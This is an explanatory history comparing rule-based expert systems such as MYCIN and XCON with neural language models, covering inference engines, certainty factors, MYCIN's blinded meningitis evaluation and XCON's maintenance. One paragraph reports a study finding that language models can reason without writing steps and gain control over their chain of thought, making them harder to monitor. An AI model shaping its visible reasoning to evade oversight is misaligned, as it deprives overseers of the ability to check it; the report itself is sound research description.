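# Expert systems and neural language models: the record on reasoning tasks, 1972 to 2026

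## How rule-based systems and language models reach an answer

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in one field by applying rules that its builders collected from human specialists. Researchers at Stanford University began work on the first, DENDRAL, in the mid-1960s; it inferred the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. Companies adopted the method, and by the late 1980s, according to Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, the phrase "expert systems" was as common in a large body of English text as "artificial intelligence". The market for such programs then collapsed. Most of what is now called AI is based on language models, which are neural networks that learn from text to predict the next word, without rules written by specialists.

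Expert systems and language models have been applied to some of the same tasks, such as diagnosing patients. Expert systems belong to symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit, human-readable statements by fixed rules. Some people now cite their decline as evidence that logic-based AI was a dead end, while others cite it to argue that the field gave up on real reasoning too early. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of how each kind of program reaches an answer.

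### Rules and the program that applies them

A production rule is an if-then statement whose conclusion or action follows when its conditions hold. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) cites Babylonian tablets from before 650 BC as early examples. According to one entry, a man who accidentally steps on a lizard and kills it will defeat his adversary. Some of the tablets paired symptoms with prognoses.

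Buchanan and Shortliffe worked on MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised physicians on antibiotics for bacterial infections. Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1975), in *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program*, printed one of its rules both as program code and in English. The rule has three conditions: the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut. Given all three, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that the organism is *Bacteroides*. (The 0.7 is a certainty factor, MYCIN's number for how strongly evidence supports a conclusion.)

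The rules and facts make up the knowledge base. A separate program, the inference engine, selects and applies the rules. The engine contains no medical knowledge, so the Stanford group could remove MYCIN's rules and reuse the rest, under the name EMYCIN, for other subjects.

A toy case shows the engine at work. Suppose a grocer's refrigerator breaks down, and a small program advises on the food inside. Its knowledge base holds a list of dairy foods (milk, cream, cheese) and three rules:

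1. IF the refrigerator stood above 8 °C for more than four hours, THEN the food got warm.
2. IF the food got warm AND the food is dairy, THEN the food is unsafe.
3. IF the food is unsafe, THEN throw it away.

Forward chaining works from known facts to conclusions. The grocer enters the facts that the refrigerator stood at 12 °C for six hours and that the food is milk. The engine compares them with the IF parts of the rules. Rule 1 matches, so the engine adds the fact that the food got warm. Now Rule 2 matches, because milk is on the dairy list, and the engine adds that the milk is unsafe. That satisfies Rule 3, and the program prints the advice to throw the milk away. No rule can produce another new fact, so the engine stops.

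Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion and works back to the facts it needs. The engine takes "throw it away" as its goal and finds the rule that ends there, Rule 3. Rule 3 requires unsafe food, so "unsafe" becomes the next goal, which leads to Rule 2. Rule 2 requires food that got warm, which leads to Rule 1. No rule concludes anything about the temperature, so the program prints a question for the grocer, who types "12 °C for six hours". It then prints a question about the food, the grocer types "milk", and all three rules succeed. If the grocer had typed "5 °C", Rules 1 and 2 would have failed, and the program would not have printed the question about the food.

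A rule-based system gives the same advice whether it chains forward or backward, but the order of work and the number of questions differ. *Control structures for rule-based systems*, a textbook chapter, recommends forward chaining when a program has a few facts and many possible conclusions. MYCIN mostly chained backward, because that kept its questions to the physician relevant. In *Major Lessons from This Work* (1984), Buchanan and Shortliffe called it somewhat surprising that such a simple and well-known method was adequate for reasoning at the level of an expert.

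Collecting the rules was the job of knowledge engineers. According to Communications of the ACM, they interviewed specialists, drafted candidate rules, ran them on test cases, traced each mistake back through the chain of rules, and asked the specialist what should change. The resulting rules held knowledge in a narrow form. In *Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, illustrated this with the fact that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain one. A production rule, McCarthy wrote, "embodies a fact only as part of a specific procedure". The grocer's Rule 2 has the same limit, since it can be used to reject warm milk but not to decide how long a delivery may stand on the pavement.

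### Predicting the next word

A language model learns from a vast collection of text, which its developers split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. For any stretch of text, the network computes a probability for each token that could come next. During training, the penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next in the text. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 when *p* = 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* = 0.01. The training procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous number of tokens.

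A language model can learn that warm milk spoils without anyone entering that fact. It predicts sentences about picnics, shops and stomach aches a little better if its weights somehow reflect the fact, and training favours weights that predict better. The knowledge ends up spread across the weights, so there is no line that a grocer could read or correct.

This first phase, pretraining, produces a program that continues text. In a second phase, post-training, developers show the model examples of good responses and reward the kind of response that people prefer, which turns it into a program that answers questions. *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online news article on an international assessment by AI scientists, reported that gains in ability were coming increasingly from post-training.

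To answer a question, the model computes probabilities for the first token of the reply, and the software picks one, usually by a random draw that favours the likelier tokens. The software adds this token to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. Because of the random draws, the same question can get different answers, whereas the grocer's rule program always prints the same advice when given the same facts.

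A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Developers typically give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics or programming, let it write out many attempts, and reinforce the ones that end correctly. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says that such models generate and compare several outcomes before settling on one. Writing out the steps helps because each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next. This turns a problem too hard to answer in one go into a series of easier predictions. The model can also note a possible mistake in an earlier step and try another approach.

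This training usually rewards the final answer. An attempt with a bad step but a correct answer earns the same reward as one without errors, unless the developers also grade the steps.

### Sound, correct and traceable

People who call a system "good at reasoning" may mean any of three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

The grocer's engine is sound, meaning that it never draws a false conclusion from true premises. It uses a single pattern of argument, *modus ponens*, which derives B from "if A then B" and A. If the three rules and the facts the grocer enters are true, the advice must be right.

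The guarantee holds only if the rules and the facts are true. If the refrigerator that stood at 12 °C for six hours contains Parmesan, the program advises throwing it away, because cheese is on the dairy list. Every step is valid, but the advice is wrong because Rule 2 is false as written. Hard cheese is still good after six hours at that temperature. If the refrigerator contains smoked salmon, Rule 1 matches and the engine adds the fact that the food got warm, but no rule mentions fish, so the program prints nothing. A grocer who takes this to mean the salmon is safe may give a customer food poisoning. False facts cause the same kind of error as false rules. McCarthy once told MYCIN, as a prank, that a male patient's culture came from amniotic fluid, and the program accepted it.

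Correcting a deductive program's rules can be difficult because a new statement never cancels a conclusion that already follows. If the grocer adds a fourth rule that hard cheese is safe, the program will conclude that the Parmesan is both safe and unsafe, and someone has to rewrite Rule 2. MYCIN avoided most of this problem by collecting evidence for and against each possibility and deciding only at the end which conclusions to keep, but this gave up the guarantee that true premises lead to true conclusions. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that in such a system the rule "if A then B" means only that A is evidence for B. Only logic engines and expert systems with unqualified rules are strictly sound, so MYCIN, the most famous expert system, lacked the strict logic that people commonly associate with such systems.

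A system can reach correct answers without sound inference. Buchanan and Shortliffe use a safe to explain the difference between an algorithm and a heuristic. Trying every combination is an algorithm, and it is certain to open the safe eventually. Listening for the tumblers is a heuristic, which is much faster and usually works but has no guarantee. Buchanan and Shortliffe class medical rules as heuristics, and language models belong in the same category. A language model can give good advice about Parmesan even if nobody anticipated the question, because text about keeping cheese is plentiful. But next-word prediction does not ensure that the advice follows logically from any premises, and the only way to find out how often it is right is to ask many questions and count the correct answers. MYCIN's developers likewise said that nobody could prove its conclusions correct, and they relied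 instead on specialists' judgements of its advice on real cases.

A rule-based system can let people trace and check its answers. Davis and colleagues did not want MYCIN to be a "black box", and gave this as perhaps the main reason for choosing symbolic reasoning over purely statistical methods. A physician could type WHY in reply to any question to see the rule that had prompted it. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that needed the first rule's result, and so on up the chain. HOW displayed the rules behind a conclusion already reached. In the grocer's program, typing WHY repeatedly after the question about temperature would display Rule 1, then Rule 2, then Rule 3. These explanations are exact because they show the rules the engine ran, but they are shallow. They do not explain why warm milk is dangerous, because no rule contains that information, and a physician could not get the medical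 theory behind MYCIN's rules from the program.

A language model will explain its answer on request, often more fully and readably than MYCIN did. It generates the explanation by predicting text, as it does all its output, so the explanation may not match the computation that led to the answer. A reasoning model's chain of thought, the steps it writes on the way to its answer, is better evidence because the model uses those steps to reach the answer. It is uncertain how long the chain of thought will remain good evidence. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from the AI company OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better in pretraining also reason better without writing any steps down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its written steps contain. They expect more capable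 models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

The grocer's program is also brittle, which means that its performance falls sharply just outside the cases it was built for. No check on its logic would reveal this weakness, and the drop often comes without warning because a wrong answer looks exactly like a right one.

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they are hard to extend beyond their designers' plans and usually give no sign of their own limits. For example, when told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended only two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die first. McCarthy assumed that any physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well, so the program was tolerable as long as its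 user had the common sense it lacked. When a user entered a bacterium that was missing from its list, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response", which is a far better way to fail because the physician can see it.

Language models also have limits, though nobody set them deliberately. Heise online reported that the 2026 assessment found uneven performance, with the same models able to do well in complex settings but fail at counting objects. A patient reader can find what is missing from an expert system by going through its rules, whereas a language model's limits show up only in testing.

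How the two kinds of system compare therefore depends on the test. An exam with an answer key measures whether final answers are correct, not how a system reached them. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal argument, measures soundness, but only on problems that someone has put into formal language. A panel of specialists who read a program's advice measures its agreement with specialists, who also disagree among themselves. Test cases from the middle of a system's field will not reveal its brittleness at the edge. None of these tests can settle which kind of system reasons better in general, but they can show which did better on particular tasks under a particular test.

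## MYCIN and the first blinded test against specialists, 1972–1984

Early AI researchers mostly looked for problem-solving methods that would work in any subject. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, DENDRAL was the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge instead. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum started it to interpret data from a mass spectrometer, an instrument that bombards a chemical sample with high-energy electrons and records the fragments. DENDRAL generated possible structures for the molecule and relied on chemical rules to keep the search manageable, because the number of possible structures grows very rapidly with the size of the molecule.

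Feigenbaum concluded that a program's power comes more from its knowledge of its subject than from its general method of inference. If this knowledge thesis is right, a program with a very simple inference engine should match specialists once it contains enough of their knowledge. In 1972 some of the Stanford researchers began a medical program that would test this.

### From prescription monitor to consultant

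MYCIN began as a plan for a warning system. Stanley Cohen, Stanford's chief of clinical pharmacology, had been working on a program that flagged dangerous drug combinations. He, Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, a medical student, wanted to build a similar program to flag badly chosen antibiotics. It would have needed data from three separate Stanford computers, as well as expert knowledge of antibiotics to identify poor prescriptions. The group therefore dropped the links between computers and built a consultation program into which physicians typed the facts.

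The consultant's task was hard because a physician often has to treat a severe infection before the laboratory has identified the organism. In the first day or two, the evidence seldom points to a single cause. The physician chooses drugs that cover the most likely and most dangerous organisms, while avoiding drugs the patient cannot take. MYCIN held a list of 120 organisms and looked for evidence for and against them. It had 200 rules in 1975. By 1978, after the group extended it from blood infections to include meningitis, it had 450 to 500 rules, depending on the count, and about 1,000 facts in tables.

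*Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) gives several of MYCIN's rules in English. Rule 037 applies to an organism whose identity is uncertain. If the organism is rod-shaped, grows in oxygen and is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a certainty factor of 0.8, that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. Rule 145 is absolute and rules out five named antibiotics if the patient has meningitis.

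MYCIN chained backward from the choice of drugs to the likely organisms, and through rules such as Rule 037 to the organism's stain and shape, which the physician had to supply. It tried all the relevant rules instead of stopping at the first successful one, because each could add evidence. This procedure could produce foolish questions, so the developers added a rule that a male patient is not pregnant, which ran as soon as the physician entered the patient's sex, and a check that skipped any rule with a condition already known to be false.

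The group wanted to see whether rules alone could do the whole job. They could do nearly all of it, but choosing the best combination of drugs meant comparing many options against one another, so the programmers wrote specialised procedures for that step.

The rules also supplied the explanations that a physician could call up with WHY and HOW. Questions about why MYCIN had rejected an organism were harder to answer. The program kept no record of the rules it had not used, so it had to search the knowledge base for rules that might have applied and work out why each had not. William Clancey, a member of the group, built a tutoring program on MYCIN's rules, and the project's researchers concluded that the rules were inadequate for teaching on their own. Many went straight from an observation to a conclusion, without the intermediate steps that would have helped a student remember the connection.

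### The arithmetic of certainty factors

DENDRAL's rules had no degrees of belief. The physicians who supplied MYCIN's rules kept using phrases such as "lends credence to", so the program needed a way to weigh evidence. A full probabilistic treatment would have required many more numbers than the specialists could supply. Instead, for each rule, the developers asked them how much more strongly they believed the conclusion once they knew that the conditions held.

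If *P(h)* is the probability of a conclusion before the evidence and *P(h|e)* the probability afterwards, the certainty factor for favourable evidence is roughly

(*P(h|e)* − *P(h)*) / (1 − *P(h)*).

When evidence supports a conclusion, MYCIN's certainty factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Evidence that raises a probability from 0.2 to 0.68 removes 0.48 of the 0.8 that was in doubt, for a factor of 0.6.

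When a rule has several conditions joined by AND, the engine takes the lowest of their certainties and multiplies it by the rule's certainty factor. Suppose a physician is sure of the stain and the shape but enters 0.7 for growth in oxygen. Rule 037 then supports its conclusion at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A condition with certainty 0.2 or less counts as unknown and the rule fails, so the program doesn't ask the physician more questions about an unlikely possibility.

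If two rules bear on the same conclusion with factors *X* and *Y*, MYCIN combined them as follows:

- both positive: *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*)
- both negative: *X* + *Y*(1 + *X*)
- opposite signs: (*X* + *Y*) / (1 − the smaller of |*X*| and |*Y*|)

Two rules that support the same conclusion with certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.4 give a combined value of 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.76. The first rule removes 60% of the doubt, and the second removes 40% of what is left. The order of the rules doesn't change the result.

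The formula for opposite signs corrected a flaw in an earlier method. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984), explains that MYCIN originally added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted one total from the other. Eight or nine favourable rules could bring a conclusion to 0.999, but a single contrary rule at 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just under the threshold, and MYCIN would discard it. The revised formula gives about 0.99 in the same case.

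A more serious flaw remained, because the arithmetic for two supporting rules makes sense only if they rest on separate evidence. For example, one rule might take cloudy spinal fluid as evidence of bacterial meningitis at 0.6, and another might give the same weight to a high white cell count in that fluid. White cells make the fluid cloudy, so the two findings are largely the same. MYCIN would still compute 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84, but if the second finding adds nothing, the answer should stay at 0.6.

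*Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that nothing inside the program prevented this. The developers had written overlapping rules on purpose, so that a consultation could still succeed when a test result was missing, and they relied on the rule writers to spot the overlaps and lower the numbers. Even weak evidence adds up under this scheme. Ten rules at 0.2 give 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89, and enough small clues will bring any hypothesis close to certainty.

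Certainty factors could also rank hypotheses wrongly. Suppose evidence raises the probability of a common disease from 0.7 to 0.85, and that of a rare one from 0.1 to 0.64. The formula gives 0.5 for the common disease and 0.6 for the rare one, although the common disease is still more probable. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, set out the model's hidden assumptions, and the MYCIN group accepted that the model might work poorly in a field that required a single best diagnosis. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* later showed that the original definition was inconsistent with the formulas for combining factors. Belief networks, which explicitly represent how findings depend on one another, eventually offered a sounder replacement.

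MYCIN's certainty factors could reflect both how likely an organism was and how bad it would be to miss it. One rule gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in patients with burns, though other organisms can infect burns too, because *Pseudomonas* often kills and resists most common antibiotics.

The group argued about this by email in February 1976. Victor Yu, the physician writing the meningitis rules, was assigning factors as small as 0.05 to minor clues. Four such clues combine to 0.19 and five to 0.23, so the fifth pushes a possibility over the threshold. Clancey objected that a rule should make sense by itself, and that nobody had a reliable sense of the difference between 0.05 and 0.1. Jan Aikins, a colleague, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging Yu's system. The rules were supposed to be independent pieces of knowledge that anyone could add or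 remove, but whoever wrote a new one had to think about the others.

### The blinded evaluation

The quality of MYCIN's advice could not be judged from the flaws in its arithmetic or the quality of the specialists' rules. The group had already asked specialists to judge its advice on blood infections. The results were encouraging but hard to interpret, because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed among themselves about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports a *Journal of the American Medical Association* study that hid from the judges which advice came from the program and measured how much they disagreed.

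A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods and its meningitis rules chose ten past patients, all difficult to diagnose, from a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The set had to include at least one case each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis, and no more than three viral cases. The researchers wrote a detailed summary of each case up to the start of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summaries without modifying the program. They gave the same summaries to five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow in the field, a resident and a medical student, none of whom had worked on MYCIN. These clinicians could use any reference book and had no time limit. Including MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions.

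Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on the management of meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The specialists saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program. For each case they first wrote down their own recommendation, then marked each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The table counts the first two categories as acceptable.

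| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
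| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received the highest rating, 65%. The human prescribers' ratings ranged from 30% to 62.5%, and the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the judges had rated all ten prescribers equally (*p* < 0.01). That result reflects the whole spread of ratings, from the student's upwards, and does not establish that MYCIN was better than the best specialists. MYCIN led the top-rated faculty member by two ratings out of 80. The study supports the conclusion that MYCIN's advice on these cases was about as acceptable as that of good specialists, and clearly more acceptable than the student's.

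The judges rejected 35% of MYCIN's prescriptions and 37.5% of those from the best-rated human. In one case MYCIN recommended penicillin for meningococcal meningitis, as did four of the eight judges. The other four preferred to add chloramphenicol until the laboratory had identified the organism. They marked penicillin alone as unacceptable, so MYCIN did not win a majority on that case. In another case most judges agreed with its choice of drugs for tuberculosis, but two did not. Such cases had no agreed correct answer, so a perfect score was probably impossible for anybody.

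A less subjective measure was whether the prescribed drugs would have worked against the organism that the laboratory eventually found. MYCIN covered the organism in all ten cases, as did three of the faculty specialists and the physicians who had treated the patients. Those physicians had often prescribed several broad-spectrum drugs as a precaution. In eight cases they prescribed two or three, and in six of the eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN was more selective. Five of the seven failures by other prescribers concerned a single patient with tuberculous meningitis, whose week of headaches and other neurological symptoms before admission was a subtle clue. Yu and colleagues attributed much of MYCIN's success to thoroughness, since a rare disease stays in a program once someone has entered it.

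The blinding was good, but Yu had written the meningitis rules and was also the study's lead author. Ten cases are few, though Yu and colleagues pointed out that the judges already had 100 prescriptions to assess. *Major Lessons from This Work* later described the cases as randomly selected, but the physician had picked them for variety and difficulty. Their difficulty made the test demanding, but every patient had meningitis, so it revealed little about how MYCIN would perform at the edge of its field. The test also left out a large part of a physician's work, because people had already examined the patients and summarized the findings. The judges saw only the prescriptions, so they could approve a good choice based on poor reasoning.

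### How much the numbers mattered

MYCIN did well despite its questionable arithmetic. In 1979 Clancey and Gregory Cooper reran the same ten cases with cruder certainty factors. MYCIN stored each factor as a whole number up to 1,000. Clancey and Cooper divided that scale into ten, five, four, three or two equal steps, rounded every rule's factor to the nearest step, and checked whether the program's list of organisms or its choice of drugs changed.

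With ten steps or five, the recommended drugs stayed the same in all ten cases. With four steps and with three, they changed in one case each. With two steps, the only values were 0, 0.5 and 1, so a rule at 0.2 rounded to 0 and had no effect, while a rule at 0.8 rounded to 1 and became certain. Apart from rules that were already certain, these had been the two most common strengths in the knowledge base. The list of organisms changed in nine of the ten cases, but the drugs changed in only three.

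*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* gives several reasons. MYCIN's chains of rules were short, so little multiplication was involved. Most conclusions came from a single rule, so MYCIN seldom used the formula for combining evidence, which double-counted. One antibiotic often kills many kinds of bacteria, so different lists of suspected bacteria could lead to the same prescription. The University of Texas at Austin's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a page of teaching notes, adds that MYCIN erred on the side of caution by treating for every organism with a certainty factor above 0.2.

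This is good evidence that MYCIN's performance did not come from fine-tuned numbers. Since the inference engine was also very simple, the most likely source is the content of the rules, as the knowledge thesis predicts. The support is indirect, because Clancey and Cooper changed only the numbers and did not measure how much the advice would deteriorate with fewer or worse rules. Part of the robustness also came from the task, because an imprecise diagnosis often did no harm to the choice of antibiotics. If MYCIN's job had been to name the organisms, changes in nine lists out of ten would have been a serious failure.

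### Why MYCIN never entered clinical use

The developers had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. They stopped work on the infectious disease rules in 1978, before the blinded evaluation was published. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that they had believed in a "better mousetrap" theory, that a program would come into use on its own if it solved an important problem well.

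The first obstacle was the time a consultation took. Telephoning a specialist was easier than answering MYCIN's questions, which usually numbered 50 or 60 and increased as the knowledge base grew. Few physicians wanted to type at all, and *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, begins with instructions for deleting a character, a word or a whole line. Some of what physicians had to type was already on other computers in the same building. A physician who thought one finding was crucial had to wait for the relevant question before entering it.

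MYCIN also needed expensive computers that hospital wards and doctors' offices did not have, because it ran only in a particular version of the programming language LISP. It covered only blood infections and meningitis, too narrow a range to justify the cost. Physicians at a teaching hospital like Stanford's needed less help with antibiotics than other doctors, or did not want it, so the group was designing for doctors elsewhere whom it did not meet day to day.

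Funding was also a factor. Medical funders wanted a finished program they could send to hospitals, while the developers thought the methods still needed research. After three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, only the AI side of the project kept receiving grants, and by 1977 the medical collaborators were leaving.

Shortliffe's next system, ONCOCIN, advised on cancer treatment and was designed with these complaints in mind. Physicians entered data on a version of the flow sheet used in cancer care, with a special keypad instead of a full keyboard. In an experimental version, the physician proposed a treatment first, and the program interrupted only if it rated the plan significantly worse than its own.

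## XCON: a rule-based system in daily commercial use, 1978–1990

In January 1980, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) put a rule-based program to regular use in manufacturing. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University had written the program and named it R1. DEC called it XCON and was still using it in 1987. Its record therefore covers the work of keeping rules correct for years while a business depends on them. MYCIN's record does not, because physicians never used MYCIN on a hospital ward.

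### Turning an order into a machine

DEC let customers choose a computer's parts individually, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. An order for a VAX-11/780, the first machine XCON handled, typically had about 90 components. Some orders lacked essential parts or included parts that would not work together. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew diagrams showing the technicians where everything went. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's account from inside DEC, describes this step as a bottleneck that many attempts had failed to automate.

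XCON took over the editors' task. It took a customer's order and produced a completed parts list with a set of diagrams. This required facts about components and constraints on how they fit together. DEC supported about 420 components for the VAX, and a configurer had to know roughly eight properties of each, such as its voltage or number of ports, for a total of more than 3,300 facts. Much of the knowledge about constraints existed only in specialists' heads. McDermott extracted 480 rules covering these constraints.

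One constraint concerns backplanes, the slotted frames that hold circuit boards. Backplanes have either four or nine slots, and a box has room for five four-slot ones. A nine-slot backplane can usually replace two four-slot ones, but not the second and third, because one power regulator feeds the first two positions, another feeds the rest, and all the boards in a backplane must draw on the same regulator.

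### A rule with eight conditions

McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, a 1981 history of the project, printed an English version of one rule, PUT-UB-MODULE-6. The rule applies while the program is placing boards in the backplanes of a box, and it has seven further conditions:

- The program has chosen the next board to place.
- The board is a multiplexer, which connects terminals to the computer.
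- The program has not yet assigned the board any space on the cabinet's panel.
- The type and number of slots the board needs are known.
- A backplane of the right type has that many slots free.
- The electrical load on that backplane is known.
- The backplane's position in the box is known.

If all eight conditions hold, the program starts a subtask to check that the cabinet has enough panel space for a multiplexer. The rule has no certainty factor, because a part either fits or does not. XCON chained forward, from the parts on the order to the finished layout.

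With enough knowledge at each step, a program can place the components in an order that never forces it to undo an earlier placement. For example, one master tape drive can control up to seven slave drives, and if an order has too many slaves, the configurer must add a part that turns one into a master. The program therefore dealt with the slave drives before counting the masters and disk drives it had to connect, which determined how many adaptors the machine needed. McDermott had expected the program to need to propose a layout, test it, and back up whenever a part did not fit. He wrote rules to test the results, but they turned out to be unnecessary.

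McDermott estimated that a typical order took 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each. An exhaustive search could involve up to 3¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, although many would lead to the same layout. XCON followed a single path. If two rules matched and one was a special case of the other, the engine ran the more specific one. A subtask ended when none of its rules matched any longer. The main exception was arranging cabinets in a customer's room, which required some search. The Carnegie Mellon group added rules for this late in 1980.

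The difficulty thus lay almost entirely in the rules, as the knowledge thesis predicts. But the choice of task helped a great deal. The group had nearly started with DEC's PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and looser constraints. McDermott thought that if they had, DEC would probably never have adopted XCON. Its success is good evidence that rules work on a problem of the right size, but much weaker evidence that they work in general.

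### From 250 rules to a live factory

DEC would not pay for the project until it saw something work. McDermott learned the basics from a DEC engineer and two manuals, wrote about 250 rules in three person-months, and demonstrated the program in April 1979. It could configure simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed, and this guess led to a promise that by the end of September it would configure at least 75% of orders correctly. He met the deadline with a day and a half to spare, but by then the program had about 750 rules. Special situations had required about 500 rules, twice as many as the basic task.

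The specialists easily described the main stages of the job, but they brought up the exceptions when McDermott showed them a faulty layout. Each of these conversations produced several rules, one for the fault and others for related situations it reminded them of.

In October and November 1979 DEC tested XCON on its 50 most recent orders. Six specialists examined the output, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of the 12 concerned details finer than those the human editors worked out. The specialists were very impressed and concluded that XCON would probably do better than people, because people's attention lapses.

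This test was less rigorous than MYCIN's. The judges knew they were checking a program and did not check human layouts of the same orders for comparison. DEC's staff and McDermott also corrected the program after every ten orders, so no single version was tested on all 50. But the cases were real and consecutive, whereas MYCIN's evaluators had picked theirs for variety. The judges were also checking whether a machine would go together, which leaves much less room for disagreement than the choice of an antibiotic.

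People at DEC expected XCON to soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly. Between May and December 1980, however, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders it processed. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, errors in the input, and complaints from people who misunderstood a correct layout. Only the first three were faults in XCON's knowledge, so if each report concerned one problem, such faults affected about 24% of orders.

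That is the same rate as 12 mistakes in 50 orders. Correcting those 12 had done little to prevent mistakes in later orders, because XCON had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of parts. The comparison is rough, since average orders had also become more complex by mid-1980. Still, the validation seems to have measured XCON's accuracy fairly well, and the mistake was to assume that accuracy would rise quickly once the known errors were fixed.

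Another complaint was that XCON added missing parts to incomplete orders, although this was one of the main reasons for building it. About 20% of orders arrived incomplete. The factories assembled what they could from these orders and asked the customer about the rest, so they could not use a diagram that included the added parts. The developers had to make XCON configure such orders twice, once with the missing parts and once without the components that depended on them.

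### Upkeep

Polit wrote that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. XCON's supporters at first had reason to expect otherwise. In his 1980 report, McDermott called refining and extending a rule-based system "quite easy", and in a later history he described two large additions to XCON that left the existing rules almost untouched.

XCON needed a rewrite within its first year of use. Adding rules one at a time had left redundancy and many special rules where one general rule would do. Four people at Carnegie Mellon spent about four person-months on a new version, which did more with about 500 rules than the old one did with 750. McDermott was surprised by how long the work took and predicted that it would not be the last rewrite. By December 1980, new features and repairs had raised the total to about 850.

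In its account of the next few years, KubeDojo's online history chapter *The Rule-Based Fortune* draws on "R1 Revisited", a 1984 retrospective by McDermott and Judith Bachant of DEC. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the last count.

| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | Demonstration, simple orders only |
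| September 1979 | about 750 | Ready for validation |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Rewritten |
| December 1980 | about 850 | In use at all DEC's US assembly plants |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | More computer models |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | All DEC systems sold in significant volume |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

Changing half of XCON's 6,200 rules each year meant 3,100 changes, or about a dozen every working day. This upkeep was a different burden from the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the slowness and cost of turning specialists' knowledge into rules. Most of what Victor Yu entered into MYCIN would have stayed true for years because the bacteria that cause meningitis change slowly, but DEC kept changing its products. XCON's component descriptions, which were stored separately from its rules, grew from 420 in 1979 to about 5,500 in November 1983. According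 to KubeDojo, wrong and missing rules became rare after tens of thousands of orders, but missing component descriptions and product changes continued to cause problems.

DEC also lacked the staff for this work. For the first year it planned a group of 12, with five people to maintain the rules, three to collect component data, three to work out how the rest of the company would use the program, and a manager. The rule maintainers needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5, the language of the rules, and the group needed about a year, with much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could take over. XCON's maintainers had no time for XSEL, a companion program that helped salespeople put orders together, so DEC had to train others. It eventually set up a training programme with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

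Soloway and colleagues reported that by 1987 XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. This was partly because of how the engine chose between rules. If a maintainer added a rule with all the conditions of an old rule and one more, the new rule would run first wherever both matched, and it could change the situation so that the old one never ran. The old rule's effect could therefore change without anyone editing it. To predict what a change would do, a maintainer had to know which other rules could match in the same situation, which was hard with 6,200 rules. Jan Aikins had worried about the same problem in MYCIN when it had fewer than 500.

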